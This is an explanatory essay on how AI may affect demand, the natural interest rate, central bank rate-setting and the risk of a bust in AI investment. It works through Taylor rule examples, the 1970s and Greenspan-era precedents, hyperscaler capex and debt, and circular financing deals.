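Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show how automation could cause a slump even though it raises potential output, because it moves income to people who spend less of it. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting its policy rate, but they find that AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the short run. Later, weak demand may lower r-star so far that even a policy rate of zero is too high to end the slump.

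*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains how competition can lead firms to replace workers whose spending they depend on. Suppose ten firms can each save $20,000 a year by replacing one worker with AI. Each worker who loses a job buys less, which costs the ten firms $30,000 in profit between them, or $3,000 each. A firm gains $20,000 and loses $3,000 by automating, so it goes ahead. But when all ten automate, each loses $30,000 to save $20,000, which leaves it $10,000 worse off.

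A single firm that sold everything would bear the whole $30,000 loss and keep the worker. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that firms would be better off with less automation even if nobody cared about the workers. They also find that better AI makes the problem worse, because firms race to get ahead of rivals who are doing the same.

In the BIS's scenario, by contrast, firms eventually stop automating. The two accounts are compatible because a firm may ignore the small damage its own layoffs do to the market and still notice that the market as a whole is shrinking.

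Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services. Workers earn $60 and spend 95% of it, and owners earn $40 and spend half. Consumers spend $57 + $20 = $77, and firms and governments have to buy the other $23. If AI then moves $20 of income from workers to owners, workers spend $38 and owners spend $30, a total of $68. Firms cannot sell everything they make unless someone else spends another $9.

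Capital owners could close the gap by spending 65% of their income instead of 50%, but they might not want to, because a person with five houses gets little from a sixth. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers an island with 100 workers and 10 capital owners, where everybody lives on fish and coconuts. If the owners received nearly all the income, they could not eat all the fish. In a real economy, they could buy things that do not exist yet, and they would also benefit from growth. If AI raised total income from $100 to $120 with the new division of income, consumer spending would rise from $77 to about $82, even though workers had become poorer.

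A collapse in the labour share would not necessarily make workers poorer. Trammell and Korinek point out that total wages could still rise. If output grew tenfold from $100 while the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would rise from $60 to $100.

The money that owners save can finance investment in data centres and factories, and the people who build them earn wages. When saving increases, interest rates tend to fall, and a project that returns 3% becomes worthwhile if borrowing costs 2% instead of 4%. Economies usually absorb extra saving this way, which is also why r-star falls in the bottleneck scenario. The process fails if rates cannot fall far enough, or if firms expect so few customers that they would not build at any interest rate.

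*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives a reason investment might stay high. Once AI can do all the thinking, physical capital such as machines and power stations becomes the scarce input, while AI is so abundant that its own share of income shrinks towards zero. Without government action, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, so firms would have a reason to keep building it, but workers would be left with almost nothing.

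Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes a better outcome. Optimism about AI first raises investment and the real interest rate. AI capital then shifts income to owners who save a lot, and their saving lowers the rate and supports a larger capital stock. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy ends up with a lower interest rate and higher wages. r-star therefore rises and then falls, as in the demand bottleneck, but workers are better off. A central bank could not infer a shortage of demand from a falling r-star alone.

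**Government transfers.** In the example, a $20 tax on owners, paid out to workers, would restore spending to $77. But $20 is a fifth of national income, an enormous new programme in most countries. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies and lower taxes on labour, which make it cheaper to employ people and so hold down inflation while supporting workers' incomes. The BIS mentions no taxes or transfers in its description of the model, so its bottleneck is best read as what might happen if governments did little.

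If AI halved the price of half the things workers buy, their cost of living would fall by a quarter. Workers whose total pay had dropped from $60 to $40 could then buy what $53 used to buy, which is still less than before, and their mortgage payments would stay the same. A general fall in prices could also make a slump worse. If the policy rate is zero and people expect prices to fall by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 2%, and they have a reason to postpone buying a car.

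Displaced workers may also find new jobs. In a scenario model Anthropic published in September 2026, AI lowers demand for office and professional workers, and some of them move to jobs AI does not directly affect, such as construction. This keeps up some of their spending, though the extra applicants may hold down construction workers' pay.

Imas concludes that output would shrink only under extreme assumptions, but that weak demand could slow growth under much milder ones. That seems right. For demand to stay too weak permanently, owners would have to keep saving, firms would have to stop investing even at very low interest rates, and governments would have to let it happen. A slump of several years requires much less, because a company can dismiss its claims handlers in a month, while a parliament may take years to agree on a new tax.

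An economy can also have enough buyers overall without everyone being able to buy. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes an optimistic case in which AI raises productivity so much that households save more and total consumption still rises. The paper treats what happens to low-skilled households with little wealth as a separate question. A central bank could see inflation on target and healthy spending while many people were worse off.

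### Public debt, ageing and other countries

AI is only one influence on r-star, and others can be just as strong. Silicon Continent's *r without g* treats the long-run real interest rate as a price in a worldwide market for assets. Households and investors buy assets to store their wealth. Governments supply assets by issuing bonds, and companies supply them through their physical capital and the stock market value of their profits. If people want to hold more wealth than the available assets can provide, they accept a lower return.

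Public debt tends to raise r-star, because a government that borrows more has to offer savers a better return. Suppose, for illustration, that extra debt worth 10% of GDP raised r-star by 0.3 percentage points. An increase in debt from 100% to 120% of GDP would add 0.6 points, slightly more than the 0.5 points that half a point of extra growth adds when the aversion coefficient is 1. AI might cause some of this debt, if governments borrowed to support people who had lost their jobs to it.

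Ageing, by contrast, generally lowers the natural rate. People who expect a long retirement save more, and a shrinking workforce needs fewer new offices and machines. SEACEN (2026), a research and training centre for Asian central banks, lists higher savings, lower consumption and weaker investment among the reasons ageing lowers interest rates. The effect could weaken as more people stop working and start spending their savings.

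*What next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2026) separates the effects of government debt, retirement, population, productivity, automation and markups (the gap between firms' prices and their costs) on the natural rate. AI could affect several of these at once, sometimes with opposite effects on the rate. Automation moves income to people who save a lot, which increases the demand for assets and lowers the natural rate. But if AI also makes companies more profitable, their shares become worth more, which increases the supply of assets and raises the natural rate.

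Because capital moves between countries, a country could also face higher interest rates without faster growth. Silicon Continent raises this concern about Europe. Suppose AI speeds up growth in the United States and raises real interest rates everywhere by one percentage point, while Europe adopts it slowly. As it replaced maturing bonds, a European government with debt equal to 100% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 1% of GDP in interest each year, with no extra growth to help pay for it.

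## How AI could lead central banks to set the wrong interest rate

A central bank needs estimates of potential output and the natural rate of interest (r-star) to choose its policy rate. It cannot observe these quantities, and AI may be changing them.

If an economy that usually grows by 2% a year grows by 4%, the central bank cannot tell from GDP alone what caused the extra growth. If it came from companies building data centres and shareholders spending their gains, the economy is probably overheating, and the central bank should raise its rate. If it came from accountants and programmers getting more done in an hour, potential output has risen too, and a higher rate would put people out of work unnecessarily. Both could also contribute to the growth.

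Aldasoro and colleagues, who raised this problem in July, point out that AI may also change the natural rate of unemployment, the level at which inflation is stable. If laid-off claims handlers cannot do the jobs that employers want to fill, there might be as much wage pressure at 5% unemployment as there used to be at 4%. A central bank that took the 5% as a sign of spare capacity would set its interest rate too low.

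### How long it takes to find out

In an overheating economy, employers compete for workers, and pay rises faster than output per hour. If capacity is growing instead, unit labour costs rise more slowly and inflation tends to fall, even though output is rising quickly.

AI makes these signs harder to read. Pay may be weak because workers fear being replaced, and prices may rise because memory chips are scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, US unit labour costs fell and employers added few jobs, which is consistent with growing capacity. But inflation was still well above target, and it is hard to tell how much of that came from strong demand and how much from expensive energy.

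Productivity figures are the most direct evidence, but revisions can reverse the trend they show. The first estimates for the third quarter of 1996 showed that annual growth in US output per hour had slowed from 3.4% to 0.4% over the previous year. Revised data showed that growth had risen from 1.6% to 2.5%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

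Even accurate productivity figures are noisy. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, New York Fed president Williams (2026) notes that annual US productivity growth has ranged from minus 2% to 7%, around a long-run average of just over 2%. Williams finds that trend growth was around 3% in the two fast periods since the Second World War and around 1.5% the rest of the time.

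Suppose annual growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, and each year's difference is independent of the others. A four-year average would then typically be off by 0.75 points, which is just accurate enough to detect a rise in the trend from 1.5% to 3%. The median estimate is that AI will add half a point, and detecting a rise that small with the same confidence would take 36 years. Economists can shorten the wait by also looking at wages, profits and prices, but probably not to a few months.

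In May, Musalem (2026) reported in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that St. Louis Fed staff estimated a 25% chance that the US economy had been in a high-growth period in the first quarter. Weighting Williams's averages by those odds gives a best guess for trend growth of about 1.9% a year (a quarter of 3% plus three quarters of 1.5%). The chance of a high-growth period is probably higher after the strong third quarter.

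Estimates of the output gap have the same weakness. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many measures of the gap seem quite useful for predicting inflation when economists calculate them years later from revised data. But forecasts that used only the estimates available at the time did much worse.

### A Taylor rule with the wrong inputs

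A Taylor rule shows how much these mistakes matter. One common version is:

policy rate = r-star + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

Suppose r-star is 1%, inflation is 3%, the target is 2% and output is 1% above potential. The rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 5%.

Now suppose the central bank believes that AI has raised potential output by 1% when it has not. The bank thinks the output gap is zero and sets a rate of 4.5%. If r-star has also risen to 1.5% without the bank noticing, the right rate is 5.5%, and the bank's rate is one percentage point too low.

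The bank could instead fail to recognize a real gain in potential output. If AI has raised it by 1%, the true output gap is zero and the right rate is 4.5%, but a bank that still thinks the economy is overheating sets 5%.

| What the central bank gets wrong | Rate it sets | Right rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Sees a 1% gain in potential output that isn't there | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Sees the same false gain and misses a half-point rise in r-star | 4.5% | 5.5% |
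| Misses a real 1% gain in potential output | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Misses a real 1% gain and a half-point rise in r-star | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A rate that is too low will raise inflation, but not without limit, because the rule raises the policy rate by 1.5 points for every extra point of inflation. The bank that sees a false gain and also misses the rise in r-star makes two mistakes that together lower its rate by one point. Once output is back at potential, inflation can be stable only if the policy rate equals the true r-star plus inflation. Beyond matching inflation, the rule adds half a point for each point of inflation above target, so inflation has to settle two points above target, at 4%, to offset the mistakes.

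By the same reasoning, a central bank that keeps failing to notice a 1% gain in potential output will end up with inflation of 1%, one percentage point below target. As inflation falls, the economy produces less than it could, and some people are unemployed unnecessarily.

In principle, the bank should notice that inflation has settled away from its target and correct its estimates. But it might blame high inflation on oil, tariffs or memory chips, which might in fact be the cause for a while.

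Some analysts think the Federal Reserve is overlooking real productivity gains. According to Employ America, a research and advocacy group, US output per hour was more than 4% above what the Fed had projected before the pandemic, and the Fed had not adjusted its policy. If the Fed had left a 4% gain out of its estimate of potential output, the rule would give a rate two percentage points too high. Any actual error is probably smaller, because potential output also depends on how many people can work, and deportations have reduced that number.

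*The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, makes the related argument that official statistics treat AI investment as a rise in costs and not as spending that will improve efficiency later. This is partly right. New servers count towards GDP when companies install them, but they also count as an input in total factor productivity, which looks weak until the servers start to raise output. A central bank should allow for that, but it still has to deal with the demand the investment creates in the meantime.

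### Why productivity can justify a higher or a lower rate

Faster productivity growth raises potential output, which calls for a lower policy rate at any given level of actual output. It also tends to raise r-star, the neutral real interest rate, which calls for a higher policy rate. A central bank that misses both a 1% gain in potential output and a half-point rise in r-star still sets the right rate, because the two errors offset each other.

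The balance between the two effects changes over time because r-star depends on how fast productivity is expected to grow, while potential output depends on how much it has already grown. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, everyone expects this to last, and r-star rises by half a point at once, but the central bank does not notice these changes. After one year, it underestimates potential output by 0.5%, which makes its rate 0.25 points too high, but it also underestimates r-star by half a point, so on balance its rate is 0.25 points too low. After two years the errors cancel out, and after four years the rate is half a point too high.

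If nobody expects the productivity gains, r-star does not rise, and the rate is too high from the start. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) compares the two cases in a model where productivity grows one percentage point faster for ten years and the central bank adjusts its Taylor rule to r-star. When the gains keep surprising people, the bank cuts its rate by about 0.75 percentage points. When people fully expect them, it raises its rate by about 0.5 percentage points. Inflation falls in both cases because firms' costs fall.

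The researchers also simulated a central bank that ignored the rise in r-star and waited for inflation to appear. Inflation rose instead of falling, the economy overheated much more, and the bank eventually had to raise its rate further than if it had acted at the start.

Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, doubted that people would spend much of their future income in advance, because many change their habits slowly or cannot borrow. The Chicago Fed researchers added both features to the model, with about a third of households unable to borrow or save, and the direction of the results did not change. In the model, r-star depends on the households that can save, even if they are a minority.

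In Williams's simulations, inflation and real interest rates depend heavily on how quickly households and businesses recognise that productivity is growing faster. If they recognise it only gradually, lower costs hold inflation down for some time and real rates rise late. If they recognise it immediately, inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point and real rates rise at once. Real rates also rise earlier when firms need new equipment to get the productivity gains, as they do with AI.

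The Chicago Fed cites a survey in which the median economist, technology worker and member of the public all expected AI to boost productivity growth significantly within ten years. Some of them may also fear for their jobs, but AI still looks closer to the case where people expect the gains, which strengthens the argument for a higher rate in the early years. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) contrast that argument with the view of Kevin Warsh and Stephen Miran that AI lowers inflation by cutting production costs.

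### The 1970s

US productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, and officials were slow to notice. Williams shows that the estimates of trend growth published by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers fell only gradually for most of the decade, then fell sharply in 1979. The government therefore thought the economy had spare capacity when it had little or none.

Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, put the data available at the time into a Taylor rule and got interest rates similar to the ones the Federal Reserve actually set. If the Fed had followed the rule, it would still have kept rates too low, because the rule depended on the same mistaken estimates. In the example above, a bank that thinks output is 4% below potential when it is at potential sets its rate two points too low, and inflation settles four points above target.

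In *The quest for prosperity without inflation*, Orphanides reconstructed what policymakers knew from 1965 to 1993 and simulated how the economy would have performed under different policy rules. He concluded that a central bank risks high inflation if it tries to stabilise output by responding actively to it, contrary to the common view. Rules that work well in simulations often depend on information that policymakers did not have.

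The 1970s show how much damage a wrong estimate of potential output can do, even when a central bank follows a sensible rule. It took very high interest rates and a severe recession under Paul Volcker to bring inflation back down. This history doesn't show that central banks are now misjudging potential output because of AI. Officials in the 1970s failed to notice that productivity growth had slowed, while officials now might see an acceleration that hasn't happened or miss one that has. The output gap was also not the only cause of the inflation. Oil prices soared, and Musalem points out that the Fed blamed inflation on oil and other forces outside its control. Central banks could easily do the same in 2026.

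### Alan Greenspan in the 1990s

In 1996, US unemployment was falling, and a substantial minority of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Fed's policy rate, wanted to raise the rate. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, suspected that computers were making companies more productive than the official figures showed. He had his staff review decades of data, which implied that productivity at service firms, from shops to law practices, had been falling despite strong competition and heavy spending on technology (Fortune, 2026).

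Greenspan thought this was implausible. In September he told the committee that wages were accelerating but prices were not, which made sense only if productivity was "rising a lot faster than our statistics indicate". The committee left its rate at 5.25%. Unemployment fell to 4.7% by the end of 1997, and core inflation declined. Revised data eventually showed that he was right about productivity.

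This is a good precedent for looking beyond official statistics, but not for cutting rates. The committee raised its rate to 5.5% in March 1997, and as inflation fell, the real rate reached about 3%. It cut rates in 1998 because of a financial crisis, not because productivity had improved. Starting in June 1999, it raised them by a total of 1.75 percentage points.

Richmond Fed president Al Broaddus had argued for higher rates much earlier. Wolman (2026), in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, quotes from the meeting transcripts. In May 1997, Broaddus argued that real interest rates had to rise because people would borrow against the higher incomes they expected. He later criticised the Taylor rule for treating r-star as a constant, because a rise in trend productivity growth could require a higher rate even with a zero output gap and inflation on target.

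Broaddus was right about the mechanism but expected inflation too soon. He voted against the committee in November and December 1997 because he wanted higher rates, and the following May he admitted that the inflation he had predicted had not appeared. A year later, Greenspan said demand was growing faster than productivity and that the committee members who wanted to lean towards raising rates had the better arguments. This fits the Chicago Fed's model quite well. Productivity gains that few people had noticed held inflation down in 1996, and by 1999 people were spending in expectation of more.

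Greenspan was also lucky. Musalem lists other forces that helped hold down inflation in the 1990s, including expanding trade, shrinking budget deficits and a recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper. He thinks these forces are now absent or reversed. Inflation was also lower to begin with. Paulson (2026) argues in *Monetary Policy and Productivity* that the Fed could be patient because Volcker had already convinced people that it would fight inflation. And Greenspan was trying to measure gains that were already happening, while a large part of the case for AI depends on gains that are still to come.

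Connolly, writing in *The International Economy*, does not regard the episode as a success and thinks Greenspan raised rates too late and by too little. In this account, low rates let investment demand run ahead of supply, and demand then collapsed as the projects were finished and the new supply arrived.

### Moving gradually

Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that a "gradual and data-dependent approach" may reduce the risk of mistakes. Suppose a central bank sees evidence that potential output is 1% higher and knows that such evidence is right half the time. It could fully trust the evidence and cut its rate by half a point, or ignore the evidence and leave the rate unchanged. Either way, it has an even chance of being wrong by half a point. If it cuts by a quarter of a point instead, it is certain to be wrong by that amount. The smaller cut is better if large mistakes do disproportionate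 harm, as they probably do.

But waiting for data can also be a mistake. Productivity figures may not be conclusive for years, and the Chicago Fed's simulation shows the risk of waiting for inflation to appear. The advice works best if the central bank is cautious about estimates it cannot trust, such as potential output, and responds fully to what it can measure, such as inflation.

The BIS calls for strategies that are robust across many scenarios but does not propose a rule. One way to make the Taylor rule more robust is to halve the weight on the output gap, from 0.5 to 0.25, which also halves the effect of a wrong estimate of potential output on the interest rate. But the central bank would also respond less to a real recession. If output fell to 4% below potential, the output gap would lower the rate by one percentage point instead of two.

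The bank could also respond more strongly to inflation. If the weight on inflation above target were 1 instead of 0.5, the bank whose mistakes led to 4% inflation would end up with 3%. But it would also raise its rate more after a jump in the oil price, when it might do better to wait.

A third option uses neither unobservable number. Each year, the central bank could change its rate by half the difference between inflation and its target. With a 2% target, 3% inflation and a rate of 4.5%, the bank would raise the rate to 5%, and it would keep raising it for as long as inflation stayed above 2%. By following this rule, the bank would eventually correct any mistake about r-star or potential output. However, inflation responds slowly to interest rates, so the bank could easily keep raising its rate after it was high enough.

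### When expectations move faster than the central bank

Gradual rate changes can fail badly if people lose confidence in the inflation target. Suppose expected inflation jumps from 2% to 4% within three months. A central bank that meets eight times a year and raises its rate by a quarter of a point each time would need a year to bring the real interest rate back to its earlier level. Until then, cheaper borrowing would push prices up further.

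Hernández de Cos warned in June that inflation expectations could shift more quickly than in the past because the post-pandemic inflation was so recent, although he noted that interest rates were starting from a much higher level. The BIS adds that letting expectations drift makes later decisions harder.

A defender of gradualism can reply that it is meant for when a central bank is unsure what AI has done to the economy. If surveys and bond prices show that people expect higher inflation, a bank that follows the data should respond quickly. Small steps can also have more effect than their size suggests, because long-term interest rates rise as soon as investors believe that the bank will keep raising its rate for as long as necessary.

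The reply is convincing while people trust the central bank, but weaker once they begin to doubt it. It also depends on the bank recognising the change in time. In March, Paulson judged long-term US inflation expectations consistent with 2%, though perhaps a little fragile. Two months later, Musalem thought they had been rising gradually.

The case for patience therefore depends on how high inflation already is. Paulson would be more willing to wait and see whether fast growth was inflationary if inflation were already at 2%. Musalem would rather restrain demand now and lower the rate later if the productivity gains arrive. Some people could lose their jobs as a result, and higher borrowing costs might delay investment in AI. But if the rate proved too high, the Fed could lower it within a few meetings, whereas in the early 1980s it took a severe recession to restore confidence that inflation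 would stay low.

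## Why the investment boom could end suddenly

AI spending may stop soon after a central bank raises its policy rate in response to it. The BIS thinks this could happen even if every company acts sensibly. Large technology companies seem to believe that only a few of them will dominate AI, so each has a reason to spend heavily to avoid falling behind. Together they may spend more than they can earn back.

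In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) calls this a strategic trap but argues that it is neither unusual nor certain to end in disaster. The BIS adds that shortages could make the trap worse. When chips and electricity are scarce, companies sign long contracts to secure them, and they still have to pay if demand is lower than expected.

### A contest between five companies

A simple contest, which is not the BIS's model, illustrates how this can happen. Five equal companies compete for future profits worth $100 billion, and each company's expected share of those profits equals its share of total spending. No company gets its spending back.

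If each company spends $8 billion, each expects to win $20 billion and make a profit of $12 billion. But if only one doubled its spending to $16 billion, it would account for a third of the total and expect to win $33 billion, for a profit of $17 billion. Each of the five therefore has a good reason to spend more.

The race stops when each company spends $16 billion. Each then expects a profit of only $4 billion, but a company that went back to $8 billion would expect about $3 billion, and one that went up to $24 billion would also expect slightly less than $4 billion. If the prize is *V* and all five companies together spend *X*, a company that spends *x* expects a profit of *Vx*/*X* − *x*. When no company can gain by changing its own spending, the five spend a total of 0.8*V*. Two companies would spend a total of 0.5*V*, and ten would spend 0.9*V*.

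Suppose AI turns out to be half as profitable as expected. The companies have spent $80 billion to win $50 billion, so they lose $30 billion, or 0.3*V*. If each had kept its spending at $8 billion, together they would still have made $10 billion.

Allowing for the risk would reduce the companies' possible losses but not eliminate them. If they knew there was an even chance that the $100 billion prize would halve, they would treat it as worth $75 billion and spend $60 billion. They would gain $40 billion if the prize kept its full value and lose $10 billion if it halved.

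In this contest, extra spending only moves the prize from one company to another, which leaves out the value of a new data centre to its customers. Because of that value, some of the spending is worthwhile for society as well as for the company.

### The BIS economist's model

*The AI investment race*, by Rungcharoenkitkul, also models companies competing for a few dominant positions, but it adds several features that make a bust more likely or more damaging.

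A company that builds early gets a head start, but it has to commit its money before it knows how useful AI will be. If all the companies waited a year, they would make better decisions, but none wants to be the only one waiting.

Debt is another reason the boom could end suddenly. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips with $30 of its own money and a $70 loan, and the lender insists that the loan never exceed 70% of the chips' value. If the chips fall in value to $80, the company has lost two thirds of its own money. To get back to 70% by selling chips and repaying debt, it has to sell about $47 worth, more than half of what it has left. With a $30 loan, it would have lost less than a third of its own money and would not have had to sell any chips.

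Finding a buyer may be hard because AI chips are of little use outside AI. The natural buyers are other AI companies, which may be short of money for the same reason. *The AI investment race* cites Shleifer and Vishny's 1992 work on this problem. Each forced sale lowers the price of chips further, which can push the next company over its lender's limit.

Companies also own shares in one another and depend on one another's orders. If an AI lab cannot pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, the cloud company that built the data centre may be unable to repay its lenders, and a chipmaker that invested in both loses money on those investments as well as on sales. In the model, a failure spreads more easily when these links are concentrated in fewer companies.

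Rungcharoenkitkul based the model's numbers on company accounts and publicly disclosed deals. In a baseline he calls conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. If demand for AI is less elastic, meaning customers buy little more when the price falls, they invest about three times the efficient amount. If these ratios applied to the $755 billion that the five hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026, about $250 billion would be excess in the baseline and about $500 billion in the less elastic case.

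The difference probably comes from how extra capacity affects revenue. If a 10% price cut leads customers to use 20% more computing power, the industry's revenue rises by 8%. If they use only 5% more, revenue falls by 5.5%. In the second case, a company can gain from building only by taking business from its rivals. No one knows how strongly demand will respond to price once computing power stops being scarce, so the range from 1.5 to three is more informative than either figure alone.

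The results also depend on the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market and that a head start helps. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic started well behind OpenAI but overtook it in revenue in 2026. However, if no lead lasts, companies could be spending to win a dominant position that none of them can keep, and their investors would do even worse.

Over-investment alone is not enough to predict whether or when a bust will come. The BIS used the model in its annual report to compare a case where AI earns the expected revenue with one where its productivity is 50% lower and some of the financing disappears. The more the companies have committed by 2030, the smaller their combined surplus, and in the bad case it can become a loss. The BIS assumed the 50% drop rather than forecasting it, so the model shows that the industry would be vulnerable to a disappointment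 of that size, but not how likely one is.

### Capex and cash flow

In the first years of the boom, large technology companies could pay for most of their data centres out of profits. That is now much harder. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the cash their businesses bring in minus their capital spending) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

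Amazon's free cash flow changed most, falling from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft still had about $18.6 billion left over in the quarter, 27% less than a year before (罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期*).

S&P Global Ratings forecast in August that free cash flow at the five hyperscalers and SpaceX would be negative in both 2026 and 2027 and recover only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Spending plans for 2027 have kept growing anyway. The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for that year's spending growth at nine American and Chinese cloud companies from 50% to 60%, which would take the total above $1.5 trillion (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

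Oracle has said more than most companies about when its spending will slow. In October it told investors that its capex would fall in the 2029 financial year, which begins in June 2028, and that it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing before the 2030 financial year. 罗 reported that its shares rose by as much as 13%, so Oracle's investors seem to want a limit on the spending.

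### Bonds and private credit

Companies that spend more than they earn have to borrow or sell shares. AI companies issued $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Morgan Stanley expected $570 billion in 2026, according to The Spectator Australia. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market, has provided about $200 billion more.

The largest borrowers can probably afford their debt. The five hyperscalers doubled it in five years by adding about $350 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, which implies a total of roughly $700 billion. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported that capex would take almost all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow, which implies a cash flow of about $700 billion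 a year. Their debt is therefore roughly one year's operating cash flow, and a household that owed one year's income would not usually be in trouble.

Smaller companies are more exposed. According to the BIS, the engineering and construction firms that build data centres have comparatively weak finances and could lose most of their new orders if a few hyperscalers cut back. Funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and other information technology firms in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. The BIS finds that these loans are larger than loans to other industries but have similar interest rates and repayment periods, and it questions whether lenders are charging enough for the risk.

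Reported debt also leaves out many promises to pay. Fitzgerald reports that at the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not started. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, so other investors are responsible for most of the construction cost. Meta will pay to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

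Long commitments could make the boom end less suddenly, because a company that has promised to buy chips for several years cannot easily stop when demand weakens, though it would then be paying for chips it didn't need. By contrast, the BIS notes that many data centre leases contain exit clauses, so a hyperscaler could leave while the building's owner still had a loan to repay.

In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS paper from January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". The BIS was more worried in its June report, partly because AI companies had kept borrowing.

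### Circular financing

In a circular deal, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI firm, which commits to buy chips or computing power. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia owns a stake in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips, puts them in data centres and rents them to AI firms. Some of the money Nvidia invested therefore returns to it as sales (Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy*).

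Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in such a company, which borrows another $3 billion and buys $4 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $4 billion of sales, but $1 billion of that is its own money. If the company then fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and its $1 billion, and the lenders are left with used chips.

If businesses pay enough to use AI, the company can cover its rent and loans, and the chipmaker's role is similar to that of a car manufacturer that lends customers the money to buy its cars. The arrangement becomes a problem if that revenue falls short. Chicago Policy Review reports that CoreWeave has $34 billion of lease payments scheduled through 2028 and that Microsoft has provided as much as 70% of its revenue, so much depends on that one customer.

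The BIS compiled commitments announced up to April 2026 and found that circular deals made up a sizeable share of the industry's financing and expected revenue. It also warned that companies disclose so little about these deals that a borrower could pledge the same chips to more than one lender. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how far one company's failure would spread.

### Share prices

Share prices could fall a long way without any collapse in AI revenue, because they depend heavily on expected growth many years ahead. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, the payment is expected to grow by 6% a year for ever, and investors want a return of 8%. The share is worth $1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.06), or $50. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5%, it is worth about $33, a third less.

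The BIS calculated that earnings at the largest companies would have to grow at well above recent historical rates to justify their share prices. The required growth often exceeded even the fast rates that some technology companies had achieved in their short histories. Such growth usually becomes harder to sustain as a company gets bigger. Investors were also accepting less extra return for taking risks than before the pandemic.

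Bond investors have been more cautious than shareholders. By June, the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt against default had started to rise, while share prices still reflected large gains. Both groups could be right, because a company with a small chance of an enormous profit can be worth owning shares in but too risky to lend to. If AI succeeds, shareholders could make several times their money, while lenders would get only the agreed interest. If it fails, both could lose.

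Investors reacted very differently to the companies' results in late October. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13%, its worst one-day fall ever, which erased about $500 billion in value. Amazon's fell by about 7%, while Microsoft's rose by about 4%, Chittum reported.

Alphabet's shares fell even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Its search business grew by only 12%, and some investors feared that AI was taking customers away from it. Alphabet also lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies. The fall is therefore not evidence of a loss of faith in AI, but it shows how quickly the shares of even a very profitable company can drop. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly warns against treating AI as a single investment, because leading chipmakers may already be earning large profits while application start-ups struggle to stand out and AI labs' valuations depend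 on optimistic assumptions about profit margins.

### Canals, railways and the dotcom boom

The BIS compares AI with the American canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the enthusiasm for electricity in the late 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. In each case the technology worked, but investors put in more money than it could repay. Investment then fell, and a recession followed.

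These examples show that a useful technology can still be a bad investment, so impressive results from AI companies don't guarantee that investors will profit. But we can't learn much from them about how likely a crash is, because the BIS chose four booms that ended badly. Four crashes in five comparable booms would be alarming, but four in 40 would make a crash the exception. A fair test would start with a list of every large investment boom in a new technology, including those that levelled off without a crash.

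According to PYMNTS, Rungcharoenkitkul adds that AI investment, measured against its pre-boom level, is on course to outgrow all the earlier booms after only three years. This comparison depends heavily on what each series covers. The five hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 is about five times what they spent in 2023, but Wachter and Wachter project that all US private fixed investment will be only about 17% higher in 2026 than in 2022. A narrow series for a booming industry will nearly always grow faster than a broad one. The BIS's chart combines national statistics, modern company accounts and a 1960 study of canals, so some of the difference in growth could come from differences between these sources.

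How companies pay for a boom may matter more than how fast it grows. Investors used to be reassured that technology companies, unlike the railways of the 19th century, were financing AI out of profits (Fortune, 2026). In the early 1870s, the banker Jay Cooke tried to finance a railway across the northern United States by selling bonds. His bank failed in 1873 when it could not find enough buyers, and many other banks and railways followed.

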